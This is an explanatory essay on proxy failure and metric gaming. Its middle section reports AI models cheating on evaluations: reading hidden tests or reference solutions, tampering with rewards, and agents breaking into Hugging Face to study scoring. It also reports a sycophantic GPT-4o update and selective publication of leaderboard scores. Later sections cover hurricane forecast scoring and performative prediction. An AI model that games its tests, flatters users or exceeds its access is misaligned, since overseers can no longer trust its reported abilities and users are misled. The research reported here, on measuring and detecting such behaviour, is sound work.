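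The experiment also left out two likely problems. The first is mistakes in human judgement, which didn't count because the gold model stood in for people. The second is deliberate manipulation of the reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their formulas might fail for more capable ones. That warning matters more now because models have improved so much since 2022.

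### Later tests

Developers can also train a chatbot directly on people's comparisons, without building a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall with these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. The reinforcement-learning formula from 2022 fitted well, but so did a simple quadratic curve in d, so the general pattern is better established than the exact formula.

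Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the result depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the largest possible improvement is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of K and log M),

where K is the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Moving further from the starting model therefore helps only until K reaches about log M. After that, the comparisons don't contain enough information to support more improvement, and further optimisation mostly exploits the reward model's errors.

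They tested the part of the formula that depends on M. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores, and they trained much smaller proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score reached when it chose from up to 8,192 answers per question. With the smallest proxies, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and M itself explained 57.1%. Log M without the square root explained 99.0%, which was too close to √log M to tell the two formulas apart. The larger proxies gave better evidence for the square root when trained on labels without noise.

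Under either formula, extra data brings rapidly diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √log M by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues used a model in place of people and didn't retrain the language model, so they don't know whether their rule holds for human preferences or in ordinary training.

### How often does further optimisation hurt?

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues looked for the same rise and fall in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. In each world, they generated a true reward and an unrelated reward at random, then mixed them in different proportions to make ten proxies. They optimised each proxy with increasing pressure, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

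So an imperfect proxy often did no harm of this kind, even when the agent optimised it fully. We shouldn't treat the 19.3% as an estimate for real systems, because it depends on the worlds and rewards the researchers chose, and some of their proxies were very close to the true reward.

They explain the decline geometrically. Every way an agent can behave corresponds to a point inside a shape with flat sides, and a reward corresponds to a direction. A two-dimensional example is a person in a room who wants to get as far east as possible but is told to go as far north-east as possible. Walking north-east also takes them east until they reach a wall. If the wall runs slightly west of north, they can get further north-east only by following it, which takes them slightly west.

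If the instructions had been closer to due east, the person would have stopped at the wall or followed it the other way. The harm therefore depends on the shape of the room as well as the angle between the proxy and the goal. An early correlation between proxy and goal doesn't show that the proxy is safe to maximise, because the correlation may hold only until the agent reaches a limit on what it can do.

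### Is proxy failure inevitable?

Braganza, Yohan John, Leigh Caldwell and Dakota McCoy argued in a 2023 article that proxy failure is an inherent risk in any goal-directed system, including animals, companies and AI. In his University of Bonn interview, Braganza says that using a proxy always creates pressure that pushes it away from the goal, but that the proxy doesn't necessarily become useless, because other forces can limit the damage. For example, a company whose internal targets lead it to make products that don't work will probably go out of business. But he adds that profit is a proxy too, so competition can't guarantee that companies serve the public.

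In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues ask when an operator can be certain that a proxy is safe. They call a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward.

| System | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 9 | 3 |

With only these three available, the proxy is unhackable, because a higher proxy reward always comes with a higher true reward. But suppose the operator could also choose a system that behaves like A 60% of the time and like C the other 40%. Its average proxy reward would be 4.2 and its average true reward 1.8. Switching from B to this mixed system would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward.

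Skalse and colleagues show that if a system can choose any random mixture of behaviours, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all behaviour exactly as the true reward does and those that give everything the same score. If there are only finitely many options, useful unhackable proxies exist whenever a mild condition holds. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected form of this condition.

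But few operators need a proxy that is unhackable in this sense. In the example, an operator who maximised the proxy would still choose C, the best system, even with mixtures available. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a weaker standard, under which reward hacking occurs only if the optimised system does worse on the true reward than the starting system. By that standard, a proxy can be imperfect, and even reduce the true reward for a while, without this counting as reward hacking.

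The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, agrees that maximising a proxy often ends badly but disputes Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's explanation. He objects that their result about unlimited losses applies only if an attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough. If the website in their example had started with a diversity and well-being of 6 each instead of 7, maximising the proxy would have raised its true value slightly, from 14 to 14.1. He also objects that their conditions rule out any limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can plainly fail even when there is such a limit.

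Neth proposes a simpler condition. Suppose some attribute outside the proxy is currently above its lowest level, and every possible situation in which it falls to that level is worse than the present one. If optimisation drives that attribute to its minimum, it must leave us worse off than when we started. This condition is plausible for many things people value. For example, a university department would probably be worse than it is now if all its papers were worthless, however many it published.

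The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The website that started at 16 doesn't meet it, because a site with no diversity could reach 17.3 by dividing users' attention evenly among the other three attributes. Maximising the proxy still left that site worse off, because the system drove both diversity and well-being to zero.

Neth concludes that the problem is "quite robust", but he acknowledges that his argument is about the long run and can't be used to predict how soon a proxy will fail. The experiments with reward models come closer to answering that question, but Gao and colleagues could see where the gold score peaked because they had access to it. An operator who has only the proxy will see the proxy score keep rising after the gold score has peaked.

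## How have AI models and their developers gamed scores?

Operators of real systems have no gold score, so they usually learn about gaming from records of what a model did or from user complaints. A model can exploit the software that grades it. Training can teach a model to flatter people because raters reward flattery, even if nobody at the company wanted that. A developer can also test several models and publish only the best result, which raises its published score without improving any model.

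### One model, three time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon. This is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* says the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

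| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some runs, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

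The way cheating is counted can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It solves three and fails three without cheating, and cheats in the other four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those four attempts are left out and 70% if cheating counts as success. The same ten attempts could therefore put its time horizon below, at or above 16 hours.

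METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which may underestimate a model that could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the runs with cheating makes a model look too capable if it cheats mostly when it is stuck. For GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving them out also removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

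METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. The highest is far outside the range METR's tasks can measure, and even the lowest depends on how much of the cheating METR detected. The wording of the instructions may also affect how often a model cheats. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

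METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so obvious, because it suggested OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. If future models appeared to misbehave much less, METR might worry more, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a more serious case from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently mainly to understand how their evaluation was scored.

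### Measuring how often models cheat

Cheating is easier to identify when honest success is impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took existing coding problems and changed their tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might describe a calculation whose answer is 2, while the test requires 3. The researchers told models to follow the instructions and not to modify the tests, so any model that passed must have broken the rules.

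Researchers altered coding tests so that models could pass only by cheating. They either changed one expected answer or added a test that contradicted an existing one. On real-world problems from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with a changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On shorter, self-contained problems, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with a changed answer. More capable models generally cheated more, although two newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

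These rates depend on the instructions the models are given. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions, but only 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any flaw it found in the tests. The same change reduced the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, from over 85% to 33%. The wording of the instructions made no significant difference to scores on the original problems, so those scores alone gave no reason to prefer the stricter version. On the SWE-bench problems, stricter wording helped much less, reducing GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

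GPT-5's rate on those problems fell further, to 9%, when the researchers let it report a faulty task and end the attempt. The same option reduced o3's rate from 49% to 12% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. A model that has to keep submitting work until it passes may therefore cheat on tasks it would otherwise report as broken.

An impossible test may also exaggerate dishonesty. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CheatBench* that a model may think the task is broken and openly repair it. They therefore chose tasks that look achievable, such as working out where a photograph was taken, and planted clues to a way of cheating, such as a file containing the answer. An agent can come across the clue without penalty, but trying to read the answer counts as cheating.

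Phan and colleagues tested nine agents in ten categories. Here are six of the agents and four of the categories, with the overall average.

| Agent | Mathematical research | Routine calculation | Professional work | Software engineering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 43% | 100% | 10% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 100% | 55% | 0% | 47% |
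| GPT-6 Sol | 95% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 100% | 40% | 5% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 100% | 55% | 15% | 78% |

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol never cheated in software engineering but always did in routine calculation. A company that tested either model only on code might have concluded that the model was honest. Phan and colleagues similarly warn that a low score on their benchmark shows only that an agent didn't take the planted opportunities to cheat.

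The percentages also count unsuccessful attempts, so they measure how readily agents try to cheat, not how much cheating raises their scores. The rules are often implicit. If an interviewer asks an agent to demonstrate its ability, the benchmark treats reading another candidate's answer as cheating even if nobody has forbidden it. That seems fair in the clearer cases, such as one where Claude Opus 5 wrote that using a colleague's protein designs would misrepresent its abilities, then opened the file in its next step. But the framing matters. In a chess task, changing one sentence of the prompt to ask for a demonstration of chess ability instead of a win against the best chess programs made cheating much less common.

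Telling agents "Don't cheat!" or reminding them to submit their own work often reduced cheating but didn't reliably prevent it. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when reminded to submit its own work. Agents that said they suspected their honesty was being tested didn't cheat less.

### Cheating on published benchmarks

Planted opportunities to cheat don't show how much cheating affects the scores that companies publish, so *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 passing attempts on five existing benchmarks. Language models judged whether each pass was legitimate, and counted it as a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly bypassed the task or misrepresented its work in a way that could affect the grade. A pass was unearned but not a violation if, for example, the agent put its work in the wrong file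 and a weak test accepted it.

The largest changes were on SWE-bench Pro. The table gives the share of passed tasks with at least one violation.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Much of the cheating involved finding the reference solution. Cheating rates were much lower on Terminal-Bench 2.1, another coding benchmark, at 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

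The audit looked only at tasks that a model had passed, so if a model stops cheating on a task and fails it, the task disappears from the calculation. This could make the drop in the last column misleading, but it explains little of Anthropic's drop. On the 36 tasks that both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 passed, the violation rate fell from 67% to 11%.

A bigger problem is that the researchers used records from earlier runs, and the agents may not all have had the same access to the internet or to each project's history. The newer models may have behaved better, or they may have had fewer chances to cheat. Luo and colleagues call the comparison descriptive and don't attribute the drop to better alignment. GPT-6 Astra's 0% in *CheatBench*'s software category makes a real improvement on coding tasks more plausible, but its results in the other categories suggest that any such improvement was narrow.

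The audit's judges are a fallible reference too. Two of the researchers labelled 39 attempts, and in 34 of them they agreed with each other on whether the pass was legitimate. The judges' more detailed labels matched the researchers' in all 31 cases where the researchers had agreed on those labels, but that sample is small and leaves out the cases people found hard.

### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

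A model rewarded for cheating during training may cheat more often, and may also change in ways unrelated to the test. A November 2025 Anthropic study, which Luo and colleagues cite, linked reward hacking in the company's production training to "emergent misalignment", meaning harmful behaviour that the training didn't directly reward. Phan and colleagues also cite experiments in which rewarding simple kinds of gaming led models to tamper with the reward itself.

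A possible remedy is to change what the model believes about cheating, so that learning to exploit a test doesn't also teach it to misbehave elsewhere. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this with about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The training environment had 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. A second version had no loopholes, to separate the effects of learning to cheat from those of ordinary coding practice. The documents did not prevent the wider misalignment.

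Teaching a model good values first may not stop it from cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested versions of gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model, that had been through "character training", which aims to give a model particular values. The researchers then trained these models on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. Character training did not prevent reward hacking (cheating of this kind), which the researchers measured partly with held-out tasks from *ImpossibleBench*.

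A model can also learn to cheat before anyone rewards it for cheating. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), some models found ways to exploit an imperfect reward without help. Others did so only after an earlier stage of training had included a trace of cheating examples. Even models that could solve the mathematics problems honestly switched to cheating once it brought a higher reward. A developer could therefore introduce the problem accidentally by training on another model's answers without removing the dishonest ones. The experiment covered one simple coding environment, and it is not yet known whether the effect extends beyond code.

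### The GPT-4o update

A model can game a score through flattery, without breaking into anything. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). It added that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

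In this invented example, training combines two scores for each answer.

| Answer | Primary score | User rating | Total with 20% weight on ratings | Total with 40% weight on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattery | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

With a 20% weight on user ratings, training makes the honest, critical answer more likely. With a 40% weight, it makes the flattering answer more likely, even though each answer's scores stay the same. The switch happens when the weight passes one third, so a developer who tested only small increases below that point could see no problem.

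The new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users had also tried the update in an A/B test and seemed to like it. This result was weak reassurance, because such tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the company had just added to training. If people tend to reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will also score well on a test based on their ratings.

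Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because the numbers were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good, and planned to let some users try certain updates early. Its explanation of the cause was its own early assessment. It didn't publish an experiment that removed only the new reward signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

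Milder forms of the problem remain. Phan and colleagues asked models for probabilities with and without information about the user's views or investments. They measured how far the average estimate moved towards the user's side, as a share of the distance it could have moved. If a model's estimate is normally 60% but rises to 64% for a user who hopes the event will happen, it has moved 4 of a possible 40 points, or 10%. The nine current models scored between 9% and 35%.

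### Choosing which score to publish

The developer of a chatbot can also gain from luck without changing the model. Chatbot Arena, a public website run by LMArena (now called Arena), shows people two anonymous answers to their question and asks which is better. It converts the votes into a score for each model. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that a model wins a vote is

1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400)),

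where lead is the number of points by which it is ahead of its opponent. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, and an 11-point lead about 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model before choosing one to release. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it launched Llama 4, and Google had ten between January and March 2025. The site didn't require developers to publish the scores of versions they dropped.

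The highest of several scores is partly luck, as with the 1,000 candidate systems in the last section. To test this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is true, but a developer who can publish the better score benefits from the noise. The intervals extended about 20 points on either side of each score. If they were 95% intervals, the standard error was about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

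The two sides disagreed much more about how large the effect is in practice. Singh and colleagues simulated testing versions of differing quality, but they reported the result inconsistently. Their summary gave a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while the main text gave about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that the result depended on how much variation the researchers chose to build into the simulation. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

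New votes reduce the effect of luck. If the winning version starts 20 points too high and then receives as many new votes as it already had, the expected excess falls to about 10 points. Arena also argued that any larger gain must come from real improvement, and that helping developers find their best model is good. But the best model for Arena's voters may not be the best for other purposes, and new votes from the same kind of people won't show the difference.

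Singh and colleagues tried to measure how much training on Arena data improves a model's score. When they raised the share of Arena data in the training mixture from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a separate test built to resemble Arena. The added data helped little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much the model would have gained on the real leaderboard.

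Arena and its critics also disagreed about whether private testing was fair. Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at the AI company Cohere and had submitted models to the site, called it an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. Arena said it had published its rules in March 2024 and let any developer test as many versions as its capacity allowed. It added that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI.

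Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently, including scores for versions that developers chose not to release. Arena planned a smaller change. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had collected another 2,000 votes.

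## Why do repeated scores drift away from the goal?

A score can change between reviews even if the system stays the same and nobody games the metric. The drop in the port's score from 19 miles to 12 may reflect easier storms or a change in the official forecast. With so few storms a month, it may also have been chance.

### Harder and easier seasons

Under a 1993 US law, the National Hurricane Center (NHC) reports the average track and maximum-wind errors of its 48-hour Atlantic forecasts against yearly targets. The NHC says emergency managers often rely on 48-hour forecasts. In 2025 it missed both targets. The first seven rows below come from Cangialosi and colleagues, and the last is a calculation from their figures.

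| 48-hour Atlantic forecasts | Track (nautical miles) | Maximum wind (knots) |
|---|---|---|
| Target for 2025 | 52 | 10 |
| Official error, 2025 | 53.4 | 13.7 |
| Official error, 2020–24 | 58.7 | 10.0 |
| No-skill model's error, 2025 | 190.6 | 23.1 |
| No-skill model's error, 2020–24 | 203.1 | 16.5 |
| Official skill, 2025 | 72.0% | 40.7% |
| Official skill, 2020–24 | 71.1% | 39.4% |
| Error at 2025 skill and 2020–24 difficulty | 56.9 | 9.8 |

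The last row is the no-skill model's usual error multiplied by the share of error that the forecasters failed to remove in 2025. For wind, that is 16.5 × (1 − 0.407), or 9.8 knots, which would have met the target, so the forecasters seem to have missed it because the storms were hard to forecast. For track, the same calculation gives 56.9 miles, which misses the target by more than the actual error did, so difficult storms don't explain that miss. The calculation is rough because official errors don't change exactly in proportion to the no-skill model's.

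The track target was simply demanding. It fell from 130 miles in 2003 to 55 by 2022, according to the National Hurricane Center's list of past targets. The agency passed in 2010 with an error of 89.1 miles and failed in 2025 with an error of 53.4. The year before that failure, it had met the target and set accuracy records at every lead time (National Hurricane Center, 2025).

The higher error in 2025 shows that a port planning around the wind forecasts had worse information than in earlier years, but skill is the better guide to whether the forecasters themselves had become worse.

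Cangialosi and colleagues attribute the miss in the wind forecasts mainly to the high proportion of rapidly strengthening storms. The 23 episodes of rapid intensification were only slightly more than the ten-year average, but the NHC issued 240 forecasts, compared with about 325 in a typical season. In a typical season, 23 episodes would have made up 7% of the forecasts instead of nearly 10%. A difference that small could add 3.7 knots to the average error only if each episode made several forecasts worse. That is possible, since a new forecast comes out every six hours, but the jump in the no-skill model's error is stronger evidence of a hard season than the number of episodes.

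A change in the mix of cases can even make an improving forecaster look worse, as in this invented example.

| | Share of forecasts, year 1 | Error, year 1 | Share of forecasts, year 2 | Error, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 90% | 9 knots | 75% | 8 knots |
| Rapid intensification | 10% | 30 knots | 25% | 28 knots |
| All cases | 100% | 11.1 knots | 100% | 13.0 knots |

The forecaster got better at both kinds of case, and the average error still rose by 17%.

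The mix of storms in a season can also make one score worse and another better. Cangialosi and colleagues found that track errors tend to be smaller for stronger storms, while rapid strengthening makes wind harder to predict. In 2013, an Atlantic season with only two hurricanes, the track error was 102.5 miles, above the target of 81, but the wind error was 10.4 knots, well below the target of 14. WSB Radio's *Atlantic sees fewest named storms since 2014* (2026) reports that the 2026 season was also weak, with ten named storms and one hurricane. Much lower wind errors in 2026 than in 2025 would not by themselves show that forecasters or AI models have improved.

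A storm's location also affects the score. Track forecasts from 2021 to 2025 were more accurate while US coastal watches and warnings were in effect, which the NHC attributes to extra observations, such as those from aircraft. An agency can also change which storms count by redefining the measure. Until 2010 the NHC left tropical depressions, the weakest systems it tracks, out of its track target. When it began including them, the error rose from 70.1 miles to 89.1, and some of that rise may have come from the new definition.

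### When the reference starts using the system

The NHC began using AI models in its operations in late June 2025, and The Straits Times reports that it added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids in 2026. These aids blend several models' forecasts, and forecasters consult them. *New Publication* (2026), from CIRA, a research institute at Colorado State University that works with the NHC, explains that the model's good results in 2025 led CIRA and the NHC to start redesigning the aids to include it.

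Suppose the official forecast is a weighted average of the AI model's forecast and all the other guidance, with a weight of w on the AI. Then

distance between AI and official forecast = (1 − w) × distance between AI and other guidance.

In an invented example, the other guidance puts a storm 30 miles west of where it will actually go, and the AI puts it 90 miles east.

| Weight on the AI | Official position | Distance between AI and official | Official error | AI error |
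|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 miles west | 120 | 30 | 90 |
| 1/6 | 10 miles west | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 1/2 | 30 miles east | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| 1 | 90 miles east | 0 | 90 | 90 |

Raising the weight on the AI's forecast from zero to 50% halves the distance between the official forecast and the AI's, but makes neither more accurate. At 100%, the two agree perfectly because the official forecast is now a copy of the AI's, and the official forecast's error has tripled. If the forecasters previously gave the AI no weight, a weight of 37% is enough to produce the port's fall from 19 miles to 12.

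The real weight of DeepMind's model is unknown. According to the National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models*, updated in June 2026, the simple track consensus is an equally weighted average of up to six models, including DeepMind's, and the corresponding intensity blend has up to eight. DeepMind's model therefore has a weight of one-sixth for track and one-eighth for intensity when every model is available. It was not listed among the inputs to HCCA, a more elaborate blend that corrects for its members' biases.

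But forecasters also look at the AI model directly and can give it as much weight as they like. Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, reports that forecasters cited the model as a reason for their confidence that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly. Norcross (2025), in *Reflecting on hurricane season 2025*, claims that by then the NHC was "routinely deferring" to the model. Norcross, a television hurricane specialist, gives no figures and discloses a small role in DeepMind's project.

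The NHC can't have been copying the model outright in 2026. In Local 10's preliminary figures, the model's five-day track error was as much as 30% below the official error. Under the limits on distances described earlier, a 30% gap means the two forecasts were, on average, at least 30% of the official error apart.

In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett says that AI and physics-based models are useful together because they make different types of errors. In the table, blending with a weight of one-sixth cut the official error from 30 miles to 10. But blending causes a problem for anyone who uses the official forecast to grade the AI.

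It also affects a port that has sensibly switched from measuring agreement with the official forecast to measuring how far the AI beats it. Suppose the AI is 10 miles off and the other guidance is 70 miles off in the same direction. If the official forecast ignores the AI, the AI's skill relative to it is 86%. If the forecasters give the AI a weight of five-sixths, the official error falls to 20 miles and the AI's relative skill falls to 50%, though the AI is as good as before. The port now gets the AI's information free through the official forecast, so it may be right to cancel its subscription, but it would be wrong to conclude that the AI had got worse.

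A baseline can likewise come to include the system being scored. Some critics wanted a consensus baseline, which would have changed in 2026 because the simple track consensus now includes DeepMind's forecast. The NHC built the current version of its no-skill model on storms up to 2004, so new AI models don't affect it.

### When the record or the judge changes

Economic forecasters have to choose which version of the official data to treat as the truth. In January 2009, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) first estimated that gross domestic product (GDP) had fallen at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. In July 2011, it put the fall at 8.9%. First estimates come out about a month after the quarter ends, when the BEA still has to fill in missing data with assumptions. It revises them later as it gets fuller surveys and tax records, and sometimes because it changes its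 methods.

Suppose two systems had forecast that quarter.

| Forecast | Error against the first estimate | Error against the 2011 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| −4% | 0.2 points | 4.9 points |
| −8% | 4.2 points | 0.9 points |

The first system looks almost perfect in early 2009 and poor two years later. That quarter was extreme. But the BEA reports that the typical revision between the first and latest estimates is a little over one percentage point in either direction, which is easily enough to reverse the ranking of two good forecasters.

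Which estimate to use depends on the purpose. A trader who bets on how markets will react to the announcement needs to predict the first estimate, while a central bank that wants to know how deep a recession is would care more about the later ones.

Problems also arise when an operator mixes first estimates with revised figures. Suppose a dashboard scores every past forecast against the latest available figures. Forecasts for the most recent quarters are then scored against first estimates, and older ones against revised figures. If the system is better at predicting first estimates, its latest scores will always look like its best, and each will get worse as revisions come in.

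Revisions to the hurricane record can change which forecasts are scored, as well as the answers they are scored against. Cangialosi and colleagues score a forecast only if the final best track classes the system as a tropical or subtropical cyclone both when the forecast began and at the hour it was for. If analysts decide months later that a storm had lost that status by a certain hour, forecasts for later hours are left out of the average, however accurate they were.

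An AI judge can change overnight if its provider updates the model behind it. In an invented example, 10% of a hospital's AI-written notes are unsafe every month. The old judge catches 60% of the unsafe notes and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, so it flags 10.5% of all notes. The new judge catches 90% of the unsafe notes and wrongly flags the same share of safe ones, so it flags 13.5%. The share of flagged notes rises by more than a quarter because the judge improved, although the share of unsafe notes hasn't changed. Rewording the judge's instructions can have an even larger effect, as it did in the audit of commercial note-writing systems.

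### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose the port's system warns that a storm will damage the cranes. The crew lashes them down, the storm arrives, and nothing breaks. A review that compares warnings with damage will record a false alarm. If a sepsis alarm leads a doctor to treat a patient early enough, the patient may never meet the criteria for sepsis, and that alarm would be counted as false too.

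*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Developers normally look for the model with the lowest average error on a fixed distribution of cases. In this paper, the distribution depends on which model people are using, so developers have to judge each model on the cases it helps to create. A model is "performatively stable" if, on the cases that result from its use, no other model would do better.

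For example, suppose the chance of crane damage is 60% if nobody expects the storm, and that each ten points on the forecast prompts enough preparation to cut the chance by five points:

chance of damage = 0.6 − 0.5 × forecast.

The developer starts with records from before the system existed, so the first forecast is 60%. After each season, the developer retrains the model on the latest results.

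| Season | Forecast chance of damage | How often damage follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 45% |
| 3 | 45% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 41.3% |

The storms are equally dangerous every season, yet the model's forecasts seem too high, then too low, then too high again, before eventually settling at 40%, where forecast and damage match. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges like this if people respond weakly enough to the forecasts and the loss function (the rule for penalising errors) is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough. In this example, damage has to change by less than ten points for every ten-point change in the forecast. If it changed by twelve, the swings would grow.

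Even a stable model need not be the one the port wants. A forecast of 40% has an expected Brier score of 0.24. A forecast of 100% would get the crew to do everything it could, and damage would follow only 10% of the time, but the expected Brier score would be 0.90, the worst available. If preparation cost nothing, the port would be better off with the forecast that scores worst. (Preparation does cost something, and crews would presumably stop believing a system that always said 100%.)

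Hurricane track forecasts avoid these problems because the NHC's forecast doesn't change where a storm goes. But track error is a fairly distant proxy for what the port's operator wants. Damage and needless closures are much closer to the goal, and both depend on what people do after reading the forecast. An operator who switches from measuring the forecast's quality to measuring its value may therefore get a score that is more relevant but harder to interpret.

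### Too few storms

Scores would still vary even if the character of the storms, the reference and the port's response stayed the same. The National Hurricane Center warns that its average error has in some years departed from the long-term trend by as much as 50 nautical miles, or nearly 50%. It adds that years with few storms may not be statistically significant, and that it is usually a mistake to project one year's performance onto the next. In Freedman's article, Hogsett similarly says that a model's results over a whole season matter more than its performance on a single storm.

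A season may not be long enough to judge forecasters either. Between 2003 and 2022, the official 48-hour track error roughly halved, from 107.4 miles to 52.5. Yet it rose from the previous year in 7 of the 19 annual comparisons, so an official who judged the forecasters on each year's change would have reported worse performance seven times. The changes could also be large: the error rose by 49% in 2013 and fell by 37% the next year.

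The number of forecasts makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 2025 track average covered 148 forecasts at 48 hours, but they came from about 13 storms, and forecasts for the same storm aren't independent. If each storm has m forecasts and the correlation between the errors of any two of them is ρ, then n forecasts carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 148 forecasts, about 11 per storm and an invented correlation of 0.5, this comes to roughly 24. With a correlation of 1, it would be only 13, one for each storm.

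The following table shows what this means for a system whose ability never changes. It assumes that storms are independent and that a storm's average error follows a normal distribution whose standard deviation is half its mean. A 20% change means 20% of the system's true average error.

| Storms in each review | Chance of seeming to improve by 20% or more | Chance of seeming to get worse by 20% or more | Chance of missing a target set 10% above its true average error |
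|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (a busy month) | 31% | 31% | 36% |
| 12 (a season) | 16% | 16% | 24% |
| 60 (five seasons) | 1% | 1% | 6% |

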